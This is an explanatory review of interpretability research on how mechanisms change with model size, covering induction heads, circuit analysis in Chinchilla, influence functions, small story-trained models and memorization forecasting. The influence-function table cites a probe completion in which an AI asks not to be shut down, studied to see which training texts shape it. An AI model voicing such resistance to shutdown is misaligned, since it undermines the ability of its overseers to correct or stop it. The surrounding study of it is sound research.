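Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads produce most of a model's in-context learning, meaning its ability to predict better as it gets more context. They measured this ability as

in-context learning score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studies 34 models, each trained once. Besides six large models, it covers models with one to six layers, with and without MLPs, some of them trained only on books. A few others have altered attention.

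In every model with more than one layer, the score jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training. A score of 0.4 means the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. The researchers call this the phase change.

They gave six arguments that induction heads are responsible, and rated how strongly each supports the claim that these heads do most of the work:

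| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and the ability appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Making the heads easier to form shifts the ability too | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads reduces the ability | Strong | Medium | Not tested |
| Some of these heads also do abstract tasks | | | Plausible |
| The weights reveal how the heads work | Weak | | |
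| Large models resemble small ones | | | By analogy |

The second argument rests on a change to attention. Normally a head can't search for "the token that came after Marta" without help from an earlier layer. The researchers let each head blend neighbouring keys, which removes this requirement:

new key at position *j* = *a* × key at *j* + (1 − *a*) × key at *j* − 1

Each head learned its own value of *a*. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they otherwise hardly develop, and two-layer models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that induction is the simplest mechanism for in-context learning, though a large model could also have others.

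Removing heads is the strongest test, and the study includes more than 50,000 removals, all in small models. The computation required grows faster than model size, because a larger model has more heads to remove and each run takes more computation. The researchers estimate that the total is proportional to the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so testing a 13B model takes about 10,000 times as much computation as testing a 13M one.

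For the 13B model, they instead gave examples of induction heads that do more than copy. One attends to the matching word when a sentence is repeated in another language. Another recognizes lines that share a pattern but no words, such as "January bird" and "April fish", and puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pattern as the current one. The examples make it plausible that such heads matter for in-context learning in general, but give little evidence of how much they matter.

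The fifth argument weakens with size because the researchers could work out the mechanism from the weights only in models without MLPs. Heads that behave identically may also use different mechanisms. In GPT-2, the researchers saw signs of a second kind of induction head that uses position information stored in the residual stream, which Anthropic's models don't store there.

The remaining argument is that all the measurements look alike in small and large models, so it would be odd if the mechanism changed with size and nothing visible changed with it. Olsson and colleagues think the best alternative is that larger models also form other kinds of heads that work in pairs across layers. If all these heads form during the phase change, the timing can't show which kind matters most.

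The in-context learning score may also be poorly suited to detecting a difference. It is nearly the same in a two-layer model and the 13B model, although the 13B model predicts much better. Most of the larger model's advantage comes from the first ten tokens, which the score leaves out.

Later evidence from open models fits the idea that larger models have mechanisms besides induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing all identified induction heads from models of 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B parameters on an artificial prediction task. The two smaller models fell to chance, while the 3B model did much worse but stayed above chance. The 3B model may have other mechanisms, or the search may have missed some of its induction heads.

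### The same timing in Pythia

Olsson and colleagues place the phase change at about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads appear in Pythia soon after 2 billion. The two ladders differ in several ways that could have affected the timing:

| | Anthropic's six large models | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Filtered web pages, books and other sources | The Pile |
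| Maximum context | 8,192 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Tokens per step at that stage | About 1 million | About 2 million |
| Nearest checkpoints | 2.1 billion tokens, then double or more | 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens |

Since the two studies agree despite these differences, the result is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of either model suite. In both, larger models form the heads no later than smaller ones. The timing matches in tokens but not in steps, since Anthropic's window corresponds to roughly steps 2,400 to 4,800, while Pythia reaches 2 billion tokens at about step 1,000. The amount of text therefore seems to matter more than the number of updates.

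However, the checkpoints are too far apart to show small effects of size. Anthropic saved its large models only when the step count doubled, so a head that formed at 2.2 billion tokens in one model and 4.2 billion in another would appear at the same checkpoint. Trott's repeated Pythia runs are better for detecting these effects. In those runs, the previous-token heads that can feed an induction circuit appeared slightly earlier in larger models.

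The timing also varies between models. Xu found that induction heads took more training tokens to form in OLMo 1B than in Pythia 1B. Theory might eventually explain such differences. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed that in a simplified transformer on a minimal task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. If maximum context length had the same effect in real models, Anthropic's should have taken 16 times as long as Pythia, but they took at most two or three times as long. In ordinary text, names and phrases often recur within a few sentences, so a longer maximum context may not make the pattern much harder to find. Commenting on the Anthropic paper, Lieberum made a related point when he suggested that the context needed depends on how useful induction is for the data.

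### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Lieberum later joined Google DeepMind and led a study of a much larger model, the 70B Chinchilla. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined how it picks the letter of the right answer on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. They scored three model sizes in two ways, by the probability of the answer's letter and by the probability of its text.

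| Chinchilla model | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model has some of the knowledge but can't use it to choose the letter of the correct option. It also failed a simpler test that only required finding the option containing a given random word.

Only one of the three models has the ability, so the suite shows at what size it appears but not how its circuit changes with size. That size also depends on how the models were trained. The researchers suspected that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because the questions were too hard for a small network. Gemma 2 2B supports this explanation, since it scores far above chance on MMLU.

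To find the circuit, the team calculated how much each component's output directly raised the correct letter's score relative to the average of A, B, C and D. Of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When they copied the outputs of these 45 components from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

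The proposed circuit has two main steps:

1. "Content gatherer" heads bring information from the text of the correct answer to the final position.
2. "Correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the matching label, and copy its letter to the output.

The researchers did not confirm every connection. They also couldn't explain why changing either of the two components with the largest direct effects had a much smaller effect when the rest of the model could respond. Later components may have compensated.

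They understood even less about how a correct letter head recognises the right label. They could reduce its queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance, and these dimensions seemed to encode something like "second item in a list". But the choice of labels also mattered. With random letters in place of A to D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect on loss. With numbers, the model did poorly and these heads didn't seem to help at all. The heads therefore appear to combine a general representation of list position with something specific to the usual letters.

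The study is good evidence that standard methods can locate important parts of a 70B model. Working out what information those parts use was much harder, and because the family had only one capable model, nobody can tell whether size added to the difficulty.

### Which training texts influence a model

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, compared four Anthropic models, of 810M, 6.4B, 22B and 52B parameters. They didn't look for circuits. They asked which training texts most affected a given output, using an estimate of what would happen if one more copy of a text were added to the training data:

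influence = − (gradient of the output's score) · (*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on the training text)

The gradients show which parameter changes would affect the output and which ones training on the text would cause. *G* describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to each combination of parameters, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. *G* has far too many entries to compute directly in a 52B model, so the team approximated it layer by layer and included only the MLPs.

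In the smallest model, the most influential texts often just shared words with the query. In the largest, they were more often about the same thing:

| Query and completion | Influential texts, 810M | Influential texts, 52B |
|---|---|---|
| An AI asks not to be shut down | Political and church history with words such as "continue" and "existing" | A scene with the lonely computer Hal; a man close to death in the desert |
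| A sum about selling hair clips | A court case about clips in a lift | A worked example about averages |
| A spoof biography of Justin Bieber as prime minister | Texts naming the band Nickelback | Political satire and fake news |
| Search code with meaningless variable names | Text repeating A, B and C | The same algorithm in Java |
| How economists measure inflation | A passage containing the answer | A passage containing the answer |

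The last row shows that size matters less for simple facts.

The team also translated two of the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the 810M model, English texts that had influenced the original queries had almost no influence on the translations, but this influence grew with model size. This seems to conflict with Karne's finding that features for meaning across languages follow a similar pattern in Gemma 3 at 1B, 12B and 27B. However, the Gemma models are newer and were trained on different data, and a finished model can share features between languages even if a particular English text had little effect on its Korean output.

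The trend towards abstraction is more credible because it appears across several topics, but the evidence is mostly a reader's judgement of selected examples. For the clips and code queries, the texts shown for the 52B model are the second and third most influential. The team also searched only a fraction of the training data.

Every size was tested on the same completions, including ones that a small model would probably never write. If the 810M model assigns the Bieber spoof a very low probability, the easiest way to raise that probability may be through individual words such as "Nickelback". Testing each model on completions to which it assigns about the same probability would show whether the trend remains.

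The reliability of influence functions is also in doubt. Grosse and colleagues say their estimate describes a small adjustment to the finished model rather than a full retraining, and they expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this partly to changes in parameters not reliably corresponding to changes in behaviour, and partly to fine-tuning that may not have converged. The second reason is less relevant to Anthropic's pretrained models.

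*Hubble*, an open suite, includes matched 1B and 8B models trained with and without planted passages, so researchers could directly compare the predicted influence of those passages with their actual effect at both sizes.

### What followed

More recent Anthropic publications are less useful for studying the effects of size. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe another model's activations in words. The descriptions became more informative during this training for all three Claude models tested (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6). However, these models differ in generation as well as product tier, and their parameter counts can't be determined from their names.

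Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and two other organisations have replicated and extended Anthropic's circuit-tracing method, which maps how features interact to produce an output. Replication makes a method more trustworthy, but establishing an effect of model size still requires comparing models that are otherwise matched.

New in-house comparisons may become less likely because priorities have changed. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully breaking models down into understandable parts. The team now concentrates on work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Such work requires the current model much more than a suite of graded sizes.

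When a company publishes a result on one model or family, outsiders have begun to test the effect of model size. Anthropic reported that directions in the middle layers of its closed models steer their output. Elie then used an AI agent to study how this structure scales in open models and when it forms during training (*J-space, open models*). Elie is not a specialist and warns that the experimental design may have flaws.

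Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They did this work in an Anthropic programme, but their main example uses Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so the work isn't an in-house comparison of model sizes.

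The better source on size is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a test of 23 open models by a pseudonymous group (inneratom-ai, 2026). The group kept only the most active neurons on each token and measured how many each model needed for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the 270M model to 21.5% in the 27B model, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. OLMo, Qwen3 and IBM's Granite followed the same pattern, with the number increasing 1.4 to 6.1 times.

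The falling share agrees with what Bernas and colleagues found for single MLPs in Pythia, but they didn't measure how much the whole model needs. By inneratom-ai's count, someone trying to explain a single prediction would have to account for about 20 times as many neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

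## Tiny models trained on synthetic text

Even the smallest Gemma 3 model relies on thousands of neurons for a single prediction, so some researchers work with models of 1M to 35M parameters, hoping to analyse the whole network. But models this small write almost nothing coherent when trained on ordinary web text. Even GPT-2 Small and the smallest GPT-Neo, with about 125M parameters, rarely stay coherent for more than a few words.

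In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether small models struggle because English is too hard for them or because the usual training text is too varied. A model trained on Wikipedia has to learn facts from many subjects as well as grammar. They removed most of that variety from the training text but kept the grammar, everyday facts and simple reasoning. Models with fewer than 10M parameters trained on this text could write fluent stories several paragraphs long.

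### Generating and grading TinyStories

Eldan and Li used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short stories in words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. Simply asking for many stories gives very repetitive results, so each request included a verb, a noun and an adjective picked at random from about 1,500 basic words. A request could also specify features such as dialogue or a bad ending. Given "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl who decorates her room in an old house until the roof falls in during a storm.

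The researchers trained models with 1 to 12 layers and residual streams of 64 to 1,024 dimensions. To grade a model, they had it continue about 50 manually written story openings ten times each, and GPT-4 scored the continuations out of 10 as if a student had written them. The instruction scores below come from models trained on a second version of the data, in which instructions precede each story.

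| Model | Layers | Grammar | Consistency with the opening | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64 | 12 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Width 128 | 12 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Width 768 | 1 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Width 768 | 2 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Width 768 | 8 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | | 6.4 | 6.0 | |
| GPT-4 | | 8.8 | 9.9 | 9.3 |

Eldan and Li found that fairly small models can write with good grammar, but that consistency requires more width and following instructions requires at least two layers. They also concluded that factual knowledge depends mainly on width, and keeping track of context mainly on depth. In one prompt, Alice has an apple and a carrot in her bag, takes out the apple, and reaches in again. An 8.3M model with eight layers continued with the carrot, but a 21M model with one layer had her take out the apple a second time. Adding layers normally adds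 parameters, but here the deeper model was smaller. They used only a few prompts of this kind.

The comparison with GPT-2 favors the small models, because all the openings were for children's stories and GPT-4 both wrote some of the training text and graded the results. The scores show that a small model can write simple English, but they don't show that it has learned more than GPT-2.

Eldan and Li also examined the models' attention heads and neurons. In a one-layer model, some heads attended a fixed distance back, while others attended to the main characters or objects wherever they appeared. In a 1M-parameter model, one neuron responded to pronouns used as subjects, another to actions, and another to the first mention of the main character. Two neurons in GPT-2 XL had no apparent role. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. They used the same 20 children's stories for both models,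 so a GPT-2 XL neuron that responds to legal or scientific text would also have had no apparent role.

### What SimpleStories corrected

*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) found that 59% of the stories in TinyStories contain the phrase "once upon a time". The dataset also has no labels and contains duplicates, encoding errors and some graphic violence. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to generate a replacement with about 2 million stories each in English and Japanese. Each request set a theme, topic, style and narrative feature, as well as the first word's part of speech and initial letter. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", occurs in only 7.5% of the English stories.

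The settings in each request also serve as labels, so researchers can look for a model's representation of betrayal or cooperation, for example. But the labels are noisy. When GPT-4o mini tried to infer them from the finished stories, it got the topic right 49% of the time and the other three labels only 15 to 23% of the time, though all four results were above chance.

The third change was a tokenizer with 4,096 tokens instead of about 50,000, built partly from common prefixes and suffixes. With GPT-2's tokenizer, the largest model had 65M parameters instead of 35M and scored 27 points lower out of 100 on coherence. Finke and colleagues didn't train a TinyStories model with a custom tokenizer, so it is unclear how much of their models' advantage over TinyStories models comes from better stories. The five models form a small graded suite, with 1.25M, 5M, 11M, 30M and 35M parameters and 4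 to 12 layers.

Classifiers trained to read the labels from the models' activations beat GPT-4o mini's guesses for every model size except 1.25M, where accuracy was often about half the best score. A 35M network with random weights reached about 40% of the best score, so the smallest model may have learned very little about the labels.

### Reading the weights

In a small enough model, researchers can try to read the computation from the weights without running any text. One way is to build the model with bilinear MLPs, which multiply two linear functions of the input instead of using the usual nonlinear step:

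output = P · ((W·x) × (V·x))

The multiplication in the middle of a bilinear MLP is entry by entry, so the weights alone determine how much each pair of inputs contributes to each output. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) identified small language model circuits from the weights. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), describes a 22M-parameter bilinear model trained on TinyStories.

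Finke and colleagues used one-layer bilinear models to compare TinyStories and SimpleStories. They set attention aside and calculated how strongly each token promotes every other token as the next one. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link was from the start of a text to "once", and 6 to 10% of the unusually strong links involved stray characters from encoding errors. In the SimpleStories model, nearly all of the strongest links joined pieces of a single word, such as "pumpk" and "ins". The quirks of a simple dataset can therefore be among the most prominent things in a model's weights.

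Ordinary MLPs are harder to read. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives one reason, which is that a neuron contributes to different features in different contexts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead split the weights into new units:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of many simple pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output.
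2. Train a second network to estimate how much each piece matters at each token.
3. Weaken the pieces that supposedly don't matter, both at random and in the combinations that do the most damage. Adjust the pieces until the predictions survive this.

The team applied the method to every weight matrix except the embeddings in a four-layer, 67M model trained on part of the Pile. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and each token needed 205 of them on average. Randomly weakening the unneeded pieces raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27% of its training. Removing them completely raised it to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12%. A longer search for damaging combinations made the predictions collapse, so some pieces rated as unimportant do matter. The decomposition's coverage is nearly complete, but it loses much of what the model learned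 late in training.

### Dictionaries tested against known units

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) presents a five-layer model trained on TinyStories. Each layer's MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active stay on at each token, so every MLP output is a sum of eight known vectors. When an SAE finds a feature in this model, researchers can look up whether the model computes with it, which they can't do in an ordinary model.

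The neurons are also easy to describe. GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to judge which other texts would activate the neuron. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The circuits are small too. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. With only 11 MLP neurons left on, the probability was 95% as high, and with only those 11 turned off it fell to a fifth. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95% of the original probability, with a median of 12. These circuits don't include attention heads, so they leave out how information moves between words.

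Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving both the correct width and L0. They scored each by

match = average, over the true vectors, of the highest cosine similarity to any learned vector

The transcoder scored 0.71 and the SAE 0.47. The transcoder also scored higher with other L0 values and with two other training methods, including Matryoshka training. The correct L0 was therefore not enough for an SAE here, although it had been enough with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial activations. The size of the transcoder's advantage may not carry over to ordinary models, though, because this model's MLP has almost the same structure as a transcoder.

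The team also trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each of its neurons typically combined about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons. One neuron responded to body parts, expressions of time and verbs that follow "they". This supports the theory that neurons respond to unrelated concepts because a small network is approximating a much wider one.

The release includes 35 models with different MLP widths and numbers of active neurons, all with the same seed and data order. Their loss approximately follows

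loss = 1.70 × (MLP width ÷ residual stream width)^−0.038 × (active neurons)^−0.015

By this formula, an MLP with 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a way to build larger interpretable models, but they tested it only on children's stories.

### The break at the bottom of the ladder

Story models look like the next step down from Pythia 70M, but the table shows that they aren't.

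| | SimpleStories-35M | TinyStories-33M | Bushnaq and colleagues' model | Pythia 70M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 35M | 68M | 67M | 70M |
| Without embeddings | Over 30M | About 30M | 28M | 19M |
| Layers | 12 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Width of residual stream | 512 | 768 | 768 | 512 |
| Vocabulary | 4,096 | About 50,000 | About 50,000 | About 50,000 |
| Training text | Generated stories | Generated stories | Part of the Pile | The Pile |

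The 33M in TinyStories-33M excludes embeddings. The model is about as large as Pythia 70M with embeddings and larger without them, so if a circuit is tidier in TinyStories-33M, smaller size can't be the reason. The cause could be the text, the tokenizer or the shape of the network. The amount of repetition in the training data also differs. TinyStories has only about 400 million tokens, so Korznikov and colleagues trained their models on it for about 12 passes, while the standard Pythia models were trained for less than one pass through the Pile.

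Pythia 14M and 31M, the smallest sizes in PolyPythias, are as small as the story models, but they form a consistent series with the larger Pythia models because they use the same ordinary training text and tokenizer. However, most of their parameters are embeddings, and they are unlikely to write coherently.

Bushnaq and colleagues' model has the same depth and width as TinyStories-33M, so comparing the two would come closer to isolating the effect of the training text, though they differ in details such as the number of heads. Training the Pythia 31M design on stories with Pythia's tokenizer would allow a cleaner test. Comparing the result with the existing Pythia 31M would show the effect of the text, and comparing the existing 31M with Pythia 70M would show the effect of size.

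### Could the mechanism be an artefact of simple text?

Story models are well suited to testing interpretability methods. If an SAE misses known units in an easy model, there is little reason to trust it in a harder one. Success in an easy model is weaker evidence about how the method will perform in a harder one, because it may work only on easy models.

Claims about mechanisms are riskier. A head that always copies the most recent name might do well in stories with one or two characters, but a news report with ten names would need a more elaborate mechanism. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) expects models trained on TinyStories to have simpler circuits, such as the indirect-object circuit, but not highly intricate ones. Korznikov and colleagues say that abstract reasoning, world knowledge and long-range dependencies are beyond their model. A model's design matters as well as its training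 text. In *Prototype Language Models* (2026), changing a few settings made a TinyStories model's structure much easier to read with little change in loss.

The best safeguard is to repeat the finding in a model trained on ordinary text, as Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) did in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*. They derived formulas that predict a transformer's weights early in training from simple statistics of the text. For the output matrix, the formula is

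weight from token *i* to token *j* ≈ steps × learning rate × frequency of *i* × (probability that *j* follows *i* − 1 ÷ vocabulary size)

The formulas for attention also depend on which words occur earlier in the same text and which words are interchangeable. In a three-layer, attention-only model trained on TinyStories, the predicted and actual weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 at a low learning rate. At a higher rate, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 passes through the data. But the loss had fallen only from 8.00 to 5.35 by then, which is like going from choosing among 3,000 equally likely words to choosing among about 210.

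Im and colleagues then tested Pythia 1.4B. They could not compare its weights directly because it has MLPs and multiple heads, so they compared the relationships between tokens in the model with those the formulas predict. Early in training, the two agreed strongly in almost every layer. The agreement later weakened, first in the earlier layers. The same simple statistics therefore seem to shape the start of training on both kinds of text, but a mechanism found in a fully trained story model still has to be checked in a model like Pythia.

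## How well small models predict larger ones, and the gap to frontier systems

A mechanism that carries over from a story model to Pythia may still not carry over from Pythia to something larger. Researchers who say that a finding "scales" can mean three claims of very different strength. For induction heads, they would be:

- *Recurrence:* Pythia 12B has induction heads too. To support this, someone only has to search the 12B model and find them.
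- *Forecast:* removing the induction heads from Pythia 12B will raise its loss by, say, 0.3. To support this, a researcher has to work out the number from smaller models before measuring it in the larger one.
- *Explanation:* induction heads are what allow a deployed assistant to continue a pattern from earlier in a long document. This takes experiments on the assistant itself, because a model can have induction heads and still do the task in another way.

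Most circuit studies on Pythia test recurrence. Forecasts are rarer, and the most direct test of one concerns memorized text rather than a circuit.

### Forecasting what a model will memorize

*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical engineer who is about to train a large model on data that include a few sensitive passages, such as personal details. The engineer wants to know in advance whether the model will reproduce them.

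The team used the same memorization test as the original Pythia study, in which a model has to reproduce 32 tokens exactly after reading the 32 before them. It then treated the result from a smaller model, or from an early checkpoint, as a forecast for the finished Pythia 12B, and scored it in two ways:

precision = sequences both models memorized ÷ sequences the predictor memorized

recall = sequences both models memorized ÷ sequences the finished 12B memorized

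All Pythia models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the ratio of a smaller model's training compute to the 12B model's is roughly the ratio of their parameter counts.

| Predictor | Share of the 12B run's computation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished 410M | 3.4% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| Finished 1.4B | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B checkpoint | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
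| Finished 2.8B | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 12B checkpoint | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| Finished 6.9B | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B checkpoint | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B checkpoint | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If the 70M model memorized a passage, the 12B almost certainly did too. But the 70M missed 80.3% of the passages that the 12B memorized, and even the 1.4B missed 44.6%. These misses matter more to an engineer than false alarms, because a false alarm only means discarding a cheap trial model, whereas after a miss the engineer pays for the full training run and gets a model that leaks the passage. The engineer therefore needs high recall, and only predictors that use most of the full run's compute come close to providing it.

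With 58% of the computation of a full 12B run, a fully trained 6.9B model predicted what the final 12B model would memorize with a recall of 0.795, compared with 0.711 for a partially trained 12B checkpoint. The comparison is inexact because the team evaluated checkpoints on only the first 23 million of the 146 million sequences. For compute budgets above about 1% of the final run, Biderman and colleagues recommend training the smallest model possible without exceeding the final run's token count. They also suggest putting sensitive text at the start of training, which gives an earlier warning and shouldn't change the outcome, since position in training hardly affects memorization in Pythia.

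Neither precision nor recall followed a straight line when the team plotted them against computation on a logarithmic scale, although loss usually does. It is therefore hard to say how accurate forecasts would be for models larger than 12B. The team repeated the experiment on the deduplicated Pythia models but found no other suitable suite at the time. The 7B and 32B K2 Horizon models, which were trained on identical batches, would now allow a test outside Pythia.

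The strict definition of memorization may explain part of the low recall, since a model that gets 31 of the 32 tokens right counts as not having memorized the sequence. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) also tracked Pythia's loss on memorized sequences. For two classes of these sequences, the loss separated from that of control groups by steps 256 and 1,000, within the first 1% of training. Models could also reproduce many of the individual tokens before step 20,000, well before they could reproduce all 32 in a row. Loss may therefore give an earlier warning of memorization than exact copying does. However, these results compare groups of sequences during one model's training, and don't yet show that loss can forecast whether a much larger model will memorize a particular passage.

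### A benchmark score within 0.3 points

Ai2's forecast for Olmicro was much more accurate. Ai2 fitted a log-linear trend to the average benchmark scores of the four smaller models and extended it to the held-out 2.7B model. The prediction was within 0.3 points of the actual average, 56.5. Ai2 reports an average of 27.4 for the smallest model, so the scores cover a wide range.

Ai2 pretrained every model on 2,000 tokens per non-embedding parameter, so the forecast applies only when size and training length increase together. It can't show how the 2.7B model would have scored if trained on only the 423 billion tokens used for the 275M model. The extrapolation was also short, since pretraining the 2.7B model took only about four times as much computation as the 1.4B model.

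Between the smallest and largest models, the average score rises by about 14 points for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, it would reach about 100, the maximum for an average of percentages, at 10²⁶ operations. The trend must therefore flatten before then, but results from five small models can't show where.

An error as small as 0.3 points probably also involved some luck. When Magnusson and colleagues repeated their 1B runs, benchmark accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 2 points. An average over many benchmarks should vary less, but Ai2 tested its forecast on only one model.

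### Why a mechanism is harder to forecast

Ai2's average covers five groups of tasks, so errors in the forecasts for individual groups can cancel out. If those forecasts were wrong by +4, −3, +2, −3 and +1 points, the forecast for the average would be wrong by only 0.2 points. Errors in a claim about one circuit don't cancel this way, because the claim isn't averaged with others.

Even single benchmarks are harder to forecast than the average. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), also at Ai2, found that the usual formulas for language modelling loss could not accurately describe performance on individual tasks. They used two steps instead:

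model size and training tokens → loss on the task's answers → task performance

The intermediate step helps because loss can improve while accuracy is still at chance. A model that raises the correct answer's probability from 1% to 5% has made progress, but it still gets the question wrong if another answer is more probable.

Researchers who want to forecast a circuit in a larger model first have to decide what to measure. Benchmark scores are on the same scale for every model, but the number of induction heads depends on the threshold for counting them, the width of each head and how many heads the model has. Which heads are induction heads also varies between seeds. A useful forecast would therefore be of a functional measure, such as how much performance falls when all the heads of one type are removed.

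Some relationships also appear only in larger models and late in training. Biderman and colleagues found that the effect of term frequency on accuracy in Pythia emerged only after step 65,000 and in models with 2.8B parameters or more, so the five smaller sizes would have given little sign of it at 12B.

The learned mapping that Shao and colleagues used to transfer circuits between models doesn't avoid this problem, because fitting it requires many runs of the larger model. A real forecast would have to be made before those runs. Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits only in models up to 2.8B, so the larger models could be used to test one. A team could measure how much the indirect-object task depends on name-mover heads in the models from 160M to 2.8B, publish a predicted range for the 6.9B and 12B models, and only then search those two. It should also compare its forecast with the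 simple guess that both will have the same value as the 2.8B model, since the models below 2.8B help only if the trend predicts better than that guess.

### Tasks that small models can't do

Researchers can't trace a circuit for a task that the model can't do, because when performance is at chance, there is nothing to attribute to particular components. They call this a floor effect. Faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that a circuit keeps, also becomes unreliable near chance. A random error of 0.1 in the circuit's score changes its faithfulness by 2.5 percentage points if the full model's logit difference is 4, but by 100 points if that difference is 0.1. In the second case, almost any set of components could pass or fail.

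Pythia does little or no better than guessing on many tasks that matter for current systems. Pythia 12B scores around chance on MMLU and solves fewer than 5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, according to *Olmicro*. Researchers therefore can't use the suite to see how a mechanism for solving such problems changes with size.

Olmicro makes more tasks available because its 275M model already answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. Researchers could look in all five sizes for the circuit that picks the answer's letter, whereas Lieberum and colleagues had only one Chinchilla model that could do the task. Olmicro's design would complicate the comparison, though, because the 275M model has only two attention layers and the 2.7B has six. Some of the computation may therefore happen in the recurrent layers.

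When small models score little better than guessing, it also helps to measure the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. But the components behind a small early improvement may not be the ones that later solve the task. Dahiya and Blondin found that some of the first attention heads to affect the indirect-object task in Pythia copied the wrong name.

### The gap in training computation

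The usual estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each training token. About two are for processing the token (a multiplication and an addition), and about four are for calculating how to adjust the parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate includes only the active parameters.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This gives outsiders a rough figure for comparison. The table uses pretraining tokens where the developer lists them separately.

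| Model | Parameters used | Tokens | Estimated operations | How many times larger 10²⁶ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 12B | 0.30T | 2 × 10²² | 4,600 |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 2.7B | 5.07T | 8 × 10²² | 1,200 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32B | About 5.9T | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 90 |
| K2 Horizon 375B-A23B | 23.6B active | 15.1T | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 50 |
| K2 Horizon 32B | 32.2B | 21.9T | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | Over 15T | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3 |

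Olmicro's largest model took about four times as much computation to train as Pythia's, although it has less than a quarter as many parameters. K2 Horizon's dense 32B model took about twice as much as its 375B flagship. Llama 3.1 405B comes much closer to 10²⁶ operations than any of the fully open models, but Meta did not release its training text, so it is mainly useful for checking whether a mechanism recurs in a large finished model.

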